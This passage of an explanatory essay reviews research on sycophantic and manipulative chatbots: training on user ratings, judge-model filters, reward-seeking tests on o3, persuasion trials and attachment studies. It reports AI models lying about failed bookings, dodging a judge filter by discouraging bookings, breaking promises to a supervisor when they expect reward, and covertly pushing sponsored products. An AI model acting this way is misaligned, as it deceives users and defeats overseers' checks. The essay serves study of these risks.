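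Williams and colleagues tried two remedies and were surprised by how little either helped. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but even when these made up 75% of it, the harmful behaviour fell only a little. The models did score better on safety benchmarks, so a developer relying on those benchmarks might have concluded that the remedy had worked.

The other remedy was a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, which read the conversations and removed the harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. In one version, the judge rated harm from 1 to 5 and rejected anything above 2. Another used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, though no version was clearly best. But with a filter in place, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the judge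 missed. This is close to what Adler feared after HH, that training against obvious sycophancy would leave the less obvious kind. In the therapy and political settings, the judge could detect the finished behaviour, but the model had still learned it from borderline conversations that the judge had let through.

Standard tests did not reliably reveal the problem either. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original on published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and the therapist trained with 2% vulnerable users showed no difference. The sycophancy tests that OpenAI promised after HH are worth having, but a general-purpose test would probably not catch a targeted model, because its questions do not resemble messages from the few people the model has learned to mislead.

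### Whether real people reward it

The main weakness of the experiment is that the users were simulated. The researchers decided in advance that some users would reward harmful answers, so the results show what a model learns from such ratings but not how often people give them. The researchers concede that the advice setting is especially artificial, because users who chose the harmful action always had a good experience. They argue that a model can learn harmful behavior even if only a small minority of users reward it, and that repeating the experiment on real people would be costly and ethically doubtful. Studies of real ratings provide some of the missing evidence.

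The best-known early evidence comes from an Anthropic paper, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). It took 15,000 pairs of answers that human raters had compared and used GPT-4 to label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer the rater chose. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also tended to favour truthful answers.

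Sharma and colleagues then tested the preference model used to train Claude 2, a network that predicts such choices, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. The lack of explanation favoured the false answers, as did the researchers' method of picking each one as the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the preference model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. Training against the preference model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contribute too.

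In later work, Shapira and colleagues collected questions in which the user voiced a false belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. The same training can therefore make a chatbot more honest on most subjects but less honest on a large minority of them.

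Agreement is often the right answer, so a study that counts all of it as sycophancy will exaggerate the problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore also assessed whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In three sets of human ratings, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and much of that preference came from cases where the user was right. This weakens the simple explanation that models learn flattery because people reward it.

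The averages hide a large difference between two datasets. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers to their own questions, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. A man who asks whether he was right to read his wife's messages, and then gives the reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, is more like the Chatbot Arena visitors. The contrast fits Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, but doesn't prove him right, because the datasets differ in many other ways.

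Removing human raters would not remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model against an AI judge whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than one whose judge played those values down. Across 14 finished models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 points.

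Meta has also trained a chatbot on the reactions of real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a reward model to predict which answers would receive a heart emoji, and added its score to existing scores for helpfulness and safety. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. They then compared three versions of the chatbot on live users, with at least a million prompts each.

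The version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, although users gave a heart to only about one answer in 800. Its tone became more cheerful, and the rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%, and its safety score also slipped. People often gave a heart at the end of a conversation, so a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one, and the chatbot began saying goodbye to people who had not finished. The share of its answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

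Han and colleagues report nothing like the simulated therapist's encouragement of drug use. They also used a safety score in training, which may have helped. But they trained that score on adversarial prompts with harmful intent, so it might not detect a chatbot that gave bad advice to a few vulnerable people. The experiment shows that training partly on real users' approval can change how a chatbot talks to them and lower its helpfulness score.

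### Training to win an audience

Companies may also train models to win over people who never talk to the models, such as shoppers and voters. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts about the news. GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, chose between pairs of messages, and the model learned from the winners. In one version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful and used GPT-4o to check their messages for false or misleading claims.

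El and Zou's headline figures are a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% gain in engagement alongside a 188.6% rise in disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so 7.5% means that the trained model won 57.5% of its contests with the original. The rises in deception are relative to low starting rates. The sales figures also come from two different training methods. The table below uses only the method based on the audience's comments, so each row describes a single trained model.

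| Task | Model | Contests won against the original | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

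Deception rose in five of the six cases and fell in the other. El and Zou also tested the Llama sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), very close to the simulated result.

But misrepresentation in those pitches rose by only about a third of a percentage point, far too little to explain a six-point gain. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, probably more appealing writing. The extra deception looks like a side effect of training for sales, and the model could have given up nearly all of it without losing many sales.

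### A habit or an aim

A side effect like this can arise without a plan. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the process in a toy system whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. The actions also had an unrelated trait, which became more common during training when it tended to accompany quality and rarer when it tended to accompany poor quality. Meta's chatbot probably acquired its goodbyes in a similar way. It kept saying "bye" even to a user who was typing gibberish, which looks like a habit that had spread beyond the situations where it led to reward.

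The booking assistant switched from lying to discouraging bookings over many rounds of training, as the filter removed one kind of answer and the ratings strengthened another. The switch therefore doesn't show that the assistant was acting on an aim. The finished model may have had only a different habit. To find out, someone would have to block the new method after training had ended.

The model's written reasoning does not settle whether it planned to manipulate users, because such reasoning does not always reflect what actually produces an answer. When Williams and colleagues let the trained therapist model reason in a hidden scratchpad before it answered, it quite often wrote about manipulating or deceiving the user, nearly always supposedly for the user's own good. The researchers were most struck by how the model rationalised whatever training had rewarded, even if it had to misread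 the user's situation to do so.

A better test is to change what a model believes earns a high score and see whether its behaviour changes too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) did this with versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader, the automated process that scores answers in training, rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.

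Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it could complete its task only with that tool. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version had been breaking the promise at about the higher rate before it read any documents, so the big change came from learning that honesty would score well. The same pattern appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify a report. In choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, the model's tendency to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or leadership also grew during training. Its tendency to favor users over leadership, or the reverse, changed comparatively little.

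The late version changed its behavior to fit a new belief about what would earn reward, even though this went against what it had learned its developers wanted, so it was doing more than repeating a fixed habit. If a chatbot adapted in the same way to whatever it believed would win its users' approval, it might try forms of manipulation that its training had never rewarded.

Such a system may have no goal beyond the conversation. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that seek a high score for its own sake from models that seek it to protect something else, such as their chance of avoiding modification or gaining influence later. A chatbot that sought only the rating would have achieved its goal once the user pressed thumbs-up, so it would have no reason to make sure he still believed its advice next week or to recruit him for anything. One that sought approval for a further purpose might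 have reason to do both. The test cannot distinguish the two, because both do what they believe the grader rewards.

The evidence also comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the same model might reason about graders when it writes code but follow rules of thumb about pleasing users when it chats. They did not test GPT-4o, and a habit of pleasing users is enough to explain its flattery, even if it never reasoned about graders.

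The longer the period a developer scores, the further ahead a model's aims or habits may reach. The simulated users rated only one or two exchanges, so the chatbot gained nothing by changing a user's outlook for the following month. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with the shorter conversations. Better training methods may remove that instability.

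After HH, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should reduce the reward for telling a man that his restaurant cannot fail, because he will eventually find out that it can. But it could also increase the reward for leaving him dependent on the chatbot or content with worse advice. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight ways of defining alignment for people whose preferences can change, and finds that each either risks rewarding unwanted influence or is too cautious.

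## How much a single conversation changes beliefs and choices

Training can unintentionally bias a chatbot's answers. How much that matters depends partly on how much the answers change people's views, which researchers have measured in large randomised trials. In most of these trials, people rate how strongly they agree with a statement, such as a government policy proposal, from 0 to 100. Some then talk to a chatbot that argues for the statement, while a control group has a neutral conversation or none, and everyone rates the statement again. The effect is the gap between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points (pp). An effect of 10 pp might mean that the average rating ends at 60 instead of 50, which doesn't imply that one person in ten changed sides.

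### Size, training and prompting

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, reported the largest of these trials. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed one of 707 political statements with one of 19 models that the researchers had told to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges without losing any pay. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people by about 9 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for a 200-word message it had written.

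The experiments also measured how much each of several changes to the chatbot added:

| Change | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pre-training (predicted from the trend) | 10.6 pp | 1.6 pp |
| Choosing replies with a persuasion reward model, open models | 7.3 pp | 2.3 pp |
| Choosing replies with a persuasion reward model, commercial models | 9.8 pp | 0.6 pp |
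| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 8.3 pp | 2.3 pp |
| Giving the model information about the user | 8.5 pp | 0.4 pp |

The persuasion reward model resembles the networks that developers train to predict users' approval, but it predicts how much a reply will change the user's mind. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised a small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 to about 9 percentage points, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little computing power could therefore build a chatbot about as persuasive as a leading company's product from the year before. Training models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations did not significantly increase their persuasiveness.

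Personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive, which is surprising given how much people worry about individually tailored political messages. The researchers gave some models the participant's opening opinion and reasons, and in later experiments also age, education, party and other details. But any chatbot can already respond to what a person says, so these details may have added little that it could not learn by asking. The experiments did not test models that could draw on months of private conversations, as ChatGPT can with its memory.

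Larger models persuaded better when the researchers gave them all the same later training. Among commercial models, which each company trains in its own way, size had no reliable effect. Of the models tested as released, the GPT-4o of 27 March 2025 was the most persuasive, at 11.8 pp. It beat the much larger GPT-4.5 (10.5 pp), Grok 3 (9.1 pp) and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (8.6 pp), which differed from it only in later training. Judging by its date, the March version was GG, which OpenAI restored when it withdrew HH. There is no sign that OpenAI was trying to make GG persuasive, and outsiders can't tell which part of the training made it more persuasive.

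A fact-checking model also rated fewer of GG's claims as accurate than its predecessor's, by 12.5 percentage points. The share rated accurate fell further, to 62%, when the prompt told GG to rely on facts. The same pattern held more widely. The researchers estimated that combining the most effective model, training, prompt and personal information would move people by 15.9 percentage points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1. In those conversations, 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

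The false claims don't seem to explain why people were persuaded. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, suggests that a model pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of reliable ones.

All these models were told to persuade, but a chatbot with an accidental lean would have no such instructions. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that case by having people in the UK talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Some copies of the model were assigned a position but not told to persuade anyone, and others were assigned no position. The copies with no assigned position moved people towards "not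 far enough" by 0.37 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which corresponds to just under 4 pp in the other trials. Copies assigned that view moved people by 0.96 points, and copies assigned the opposite view moved them by only 0.38 the other way. The lean that nobody had asked for therefore had more than a third of the effect of assigning the same view. The study covered only one topic, though, and some participants may have reported the view they thought more respectable.

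### Contests with expert humans

A shift of 10 pp is easier to judge beside what a skilled person can do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set six commercial models against several groups of people in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in all. The participants did not know whether they were typing to a person or a machine. In the first three experiments they discussed one of ten British policy proposals, for a median of 14 minutes. Pooling those experiments gives these results:

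| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

The tournament began with 1,154 entrants, of whom 87 went on to face the AI. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They lost to the AI by 4.6 pp in the pooled estimate, or by 6.0 pp counting only the AI conversations from their own experiment. In the main analysis, none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

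Forty-three of the debaters then came back for coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. After eight hours of coaching, they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims. Their effect rose by 1.0 pp, which could easily be chance, and they still trailed the AI by 4.1 pp.

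The AI had been writing 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed in a separate condition, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 percentage points, with a margin of about 1.7 points either way. The AI had no form of argument better than a world champion's, or at least could not use one in 50 words.

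That result limits how far the contest supports Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's picture of a machine that can talk anybody into anything. The AI won by doing something familiar much faster, in typed conversation, which suits it. Debaters and canvassers mostly speak, and their manner and standing might count for more on a doorstep or in a courtroom. The experiments also paired strangers, so they can't show whether a chatbot would be more persuasive than a user's sister or doctor. But ChatGPT also holds typed conversations and answers instantly, and OpenAI has no reason to slow it down.

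A more common objection is that the researchers paid people to take part in the conversations. Few voters would spend 14 minutes typing to a campaign's chatbot about planning law, and Hackenburg and colleagues raise this problem in both studies. The objection is a serious one for forecasts of mass political persuasion, but it applies less to chatbots that people already consult. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a pension or a custody dispute chose to start the conversation and is probably paying closer attention than a survey participant.

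However, people may be harder to move on matters they know and care about than on a policy they have barely considered. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That shift is real, but well below the effects on less familiar policy questions.

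### Why more claims persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead over human persuaders to claim density, the number of checkable factual claims it makes per conversation. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much people's views shifted. The researchers found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders after adjusting for the number of claims. This fits the 2025 experiments, in which telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best of eight strategies, ahead of storytelling and appeals to the user's moral values.

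Participants' ratings of their partner also fit this account. Slowing the AI down lowered their ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, by about 12 points out of 100, and their ratings of how well they felt it understood them by about 7.

The evidence still falls short of proof, because the researchers never varied the number of claims by itself. Slowing the AI also made its messages shorter and gave people more time to think of replies. Each extra claim probably adds less than the one before. In the 2025 experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 pp more persuasion. At that rate, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the AI's persuasive effect by about 7.5 pp, but it fell by only 4.2 pp.

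It is also unclear why making more claims would persuade people more. Each claim might add a little evidence, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular person. Or people may treat a long list as the sign of a strong case, without weighing the claims in it. In that last case, overwhelming people with facts would be a form of manipulation, because the quantity would bypass their judgement. Making 37 claims in about 14 minutes means making one roughly every 23 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check them.

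Participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims changed people's opinions, and made them feel they had learned something, about as much as true claims did.

These results suggest that listeners provide almost no check on false claims in a short conversation, so accuracy depends on the developer. This removes one obstacle for a system with unintended aims. If false claims were less persuasive, the system would need a good case, and its influence would at least tend towards the truth.

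### How long the change lasts

The third condition for real influence is that the change lasts. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had talked with the AI or with human experts, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3 pp. The human experts' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had registered the main experiments in advance, but not this follow-up. However, they reused the original questions and analysis, which left them little room to choose a flattering measure.

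About a seventh of the AI's effect therefore remained. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If the effect kept shrinking at that rate, almost none would be left after ten months, so most of the loss probably comes early and a small part of the change then persists. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and participants.

Surprisingly, a 15-minute typed conversation still had some effect most of a year later, which makes it unlikely that participants had merely been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But an effect of 1.9 percentage points is small. A single conversation is most useful to a system that needs a decision soon, such as approval for a payment that afternoon. To maintain a change in people's views, the system would have to keep talking to them. A chatbot that people use every day could do that,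 but these experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated persuasion accumulate.

### From opinions to actions

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before choosing, some talked to Claude Opus 4.6 and others to canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity over seven years. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and the same choice, and neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

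*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on whether a chatbot could persuade people to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The experiments involved 14,779 people in the UK. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Among people who spent about seven minutes with a persuasive chatbot, the share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than in the control group in the first experiment and 19.7 points higher in the second. These are differences in the share of people who signed, not in scores on an agreement scale.

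The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Telling the model to supply information about the issue was the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for winning signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies raised signing most, by 23.7 points. That range is narrow, and a comparison of only eight strategies could have missed a modest link between opinion change and signatures. Still, claim density seems to explain how chatbots change minds but to be a poor explanation of how they get people to act.

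The chatbot changed opinions most among people who had not supported the cause, but the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters, who needed encouragement to sign more than they needed arguments.

The most striking figures come from a shopping study. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to keep, after secretly marking a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people picked one, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to push the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label reduced this only to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance.

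The researchers also told some chatbots to hide what they were doing. These chatbots were less persuasive, but 40.7% of people still chose a sponsored book, about twice the rate expected by chance. Only 14.6% of people reported any bias, compared with 22.3% when the chatbot pushed openly. Judging from the published figures, roughly one person in ten reported bias even when the chatbot or search page merely listed sponsored books first. The subtle chatbot therefore had about half the influence of the open one but aroused hardly more suspicion than a plain list. A misaligned system trying to stay hidden could likewise accept weaker persuasion in exchange for less suspicion.

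Most people stood by their choice when they learned about the sponsorship. But little was at stake in choosing a free book, and since the sponsored titles were selected at random, many would have suited the reader about as well as the alternatives. All of these experiments used low-stakes actions, for good ethical reasons, so they can't show how often a conversation would lead someone to empty a savings account.

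### Techniques and results

A chatbot can persuade people with a sound argument or with a trick, and most of these trials count both as persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues tried to separate the two in experiments that tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on policy, finance and health with 10,101 people. In the finance task, people divided an imaginary $1,000 or a similar sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then stake some of their bonus on the result. In the health task, they chose between two invented supplements.

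Another model searched Gemini's replies for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. The researchers trusted this judge only on public policy, so the rates come from that task alone. When they told Gemini to use the techniques, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. When they gave it only a covert goal and told it not to deceive, 8.8% did. The second figure matters more for misalignment, because Gemini had a goal but nobody had asked it to manipulate people.

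Using the techniques more than three times as often did not significantly increase Gemini's effect in the policy task. Both versions of Gemini changed people more than the control group's information cards did on most measures, and their effects were about equal. In finance, the version with the techniques was better at strengthening views people already leaned towards, and in health it was better at reversing people's views.

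Propensity did not reliably predict efficacy, likely for several reasons. Some techniques may backfire. People changed less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more where it disparaged other people or sowed distrust of the person's surroundings, so a single total combines techniques that seem to help with others that seem to hurt. These correlations are weak evidence, though, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt because someone was already resisting. A model with only a covert goal could also use ordinary argument, which was effective in the other trials, and any change this produced would count towards efficacy here too.

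The effects also varied by subject and country. Gemini had its largest effects in finance and its smallest in health, where people found it repetitive and the cards were unusually convincing. When given only the covert goal, it strengthened people's views about supplements less than the cards did. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures. A developer who tested a model on British voters before release would learn little about how it affects Indian patients.

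### Argument and validation

Nearly all this evidence concerns a chatbot that takes a position and argues for it. HH and GG instead mostly praised people's own ideas as excellent. The trials make it credible that a system with an aim could move people towards that aim. They don't show that flattery does the same, and some of them could not have detected such an effect.

Suppose a chatbot agrees with everyone. On a 100-point scale of agreement with some claim, half of its users move from 70 to 80 and the other half move from 30 to 20. Every user has moved ten points, but the average is still 50. A trial that measures movement towards one assigned position would record no effect.

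Validation can also make people more certain without giving them any reason to be. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) examines what happens when a chatbot picks examples to fit what the user already believes and the user takes them for a fair sample. Suppose the man with the restaurant plan thinks it has an even chance of success. The chatbot tells him about five similar restaurants that prospered, and he treats each as twice as likely to come up if his plan is good as if it is bad. His odds double five times, from even to 32 to 1, so he becomes 97% sure. Even if all five examples are true, he should still be at 50%, because the chatbot would have found five prosperous restaurants whether his plan was good or bad.

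Of the evidence here, the spoken conversations about feminism come closest to a direct test on real opinions. Frantzi and colleagues classed between 87% and 98% of them as sycophantic, depending on the condition, using a broad definition that included softening every disagreement. Sycophancy was associated with people feeling better about the conversation and finding the model more persuasive, but it had no detectable link to how far their opinions moved. This is weak evidence against flattery as a tool of persuasion, because so few conversations were free of sycophancy that there was little basis for comparison, and the researchers did not control which ones were sycophantic. A ten-minute chat would also miss any effect that builds up over weeks, as a user comes to trust or depend on a chatbot that always takes their side.

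In the petition experiments, the people the chatbot got to sign were mainly those who already agreed with the cause but had not yet acted on it. This suggests that validation might matter more for people in that position. A sycophantic chatbot talks to such people all the time, about their marriages and business plans as well as their politics. However, none of the eight strategies in the experiments consisted simply of telling people they were right.

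## How repeated conversations build attachment and reliance

The effect of a single conversation mostly fades, but a chatbot that someone uses every day could keep renewing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each conversation moves a user 3 points towards some view, and that 80% of her total shift survives until the next one. Her total shift is 3 points after the first conversation, 5.4 after the second and 7.3 after the third. It levels off at 15, when each conversation only replaces what she has lost since the last. If she gets bored and each conversation moves her only 1 point, it levels off at 5, and if she stops using the chatbot, it fades away.

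Renewal therefore depends on whether people return and whether they still care what the chatbot tells them when they do.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish "liking" an experience, which is the pleasure a person gets from it, from "wanting" it, which is the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler may feel driven to play long after he has stopped enjoying it. Wanting matters more for influence, because a person who finds a chatbot dull but opens it every night still reads what it writes.

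Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a friendly chatbot could separate the two. They used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity as it writes. Scaling the vector up or down strengthens or weakens one trait, in this case relationship-seeking, which included joking, expressing feelings, claiming to have had experiences and taking a personal interest in the user. The researchers made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, with the unaltered model in the middle.

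In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version, emotional or political topics, and a model with or without memory of earlier chats. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered the closing questions a month later.

The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

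| Measure | Warm minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | lead shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 | no clear change |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | rose for everyone, faster with warm versions |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | fell for everyone, faster with warm versions |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | compared at the end only |

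Over the month, people came to like the warm versions less but felt sadder about parting from them, which is the divergence Kirk and colleagues were looking for. Both changes were modest. The warm versions' appeal fell by about 3 points, and roughly half of the narrowing in the gap between warm and cold versions came from people growing fonder of the cold ones. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose their daily access. This could reflect growing attachment, or it could be how people feel when anything they have done daily for a month ends.

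Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by their individual trends and found that 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. About 28% would show both trends if the two were unrelated, since about 68% of participants wanted it more by the end and about 41% liked it less. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. Where a warm version was combined with emotional topics, it was about one more for every 11.

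One measure recorded what people did rather than how they said they felt. At the end of the study, they could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to those two groups.

Almost all of these effects were strongest at moderate warmth. The half-strength warm version was the most engaging and produced the most attachment, while the full-strength version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues then scored 100 existing models for the same trait and found that the typical 2025 release was about a quarter of the way from neutral to full strength, closer to the most effective setting than to either extreme. Training on ratings of short conversations may have made models this warm, because those ratings are collected when people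 enjoy warmth most.

A month of conversations had no detectable benefit for mental or social health. The warm and cold groups ended the month with similar scores on combined measures of depression, anxiety and wellbeing. They differed by 0.04 standard deviations on loneliness and social connection, which could easily be chance. People felt a little better straight after talking to a warm version, but that effect shrank over the month. Those who discussed emotional matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

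### Flattery, understanding and trust

Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's warmth, not how much it agreed with people. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied agreement while keeping the tone the same. For three weeks, 1,364 US adults either discussed personal problems with one of three versions of GPT-4o or had no chatbot. One version supported the user's view, one stayed neutral and one raised objections. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

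By the end of the study, people who used the sycophantic version of the AI were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. The gap between these two inclinations was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale than among users of the neutral version. Users of the sycophantic version also reported less satisfaction with their real social contacts (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but they did not spend less time with other people.

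These effects are small. Satisfaction differs by about 0.2 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person with the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbot made no difference. The difference might still matter across hundreds of millions of users, but it would be hard to see in any one of them. Nobody knows whether it keeps growing after three weeks.

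Ibrahim and colleagues think the cause is that human company seems worse by comparison. People who used the neutral chatbot felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points for those who used the sycophantic one. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation led them to expect that being understood by a friend, partner or relative would take more effort, and to feel less need to discuss the problem further. This could weaken an important safeguard, because a friend who hears about a bad plan may object to it. The longer study is somewhat reassuring because people kept seeing their friends as much as before, but it did not track whether they still told those friends about their plans.

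In the two long trials, people's sense of being understood changed in opposite directions. It fell over four weeks in Kirk and colleagues' study, even with the warm versions of the chatbot, but rose slightly over three weeks in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, most of all with the sycophantic version. Agreement may keep its effect longer than warmth, perhaps because jokes and shows of affection become familiar, while each new problem gives a chatbot something new to agree with. But the trials used different models, topics and questions, and neither was designed to test this. If this explanation is right, sycophancy would keep people's trust better than warmth.

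Many people choose a sycophantic AI when they can compare it with alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with all three versions, unlabelled and in random order, and pick one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance, and 45.4% chose a version that did not take their side. People who picked the sycophantic version tended to say they did so because it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to credit it with the most useful advice.

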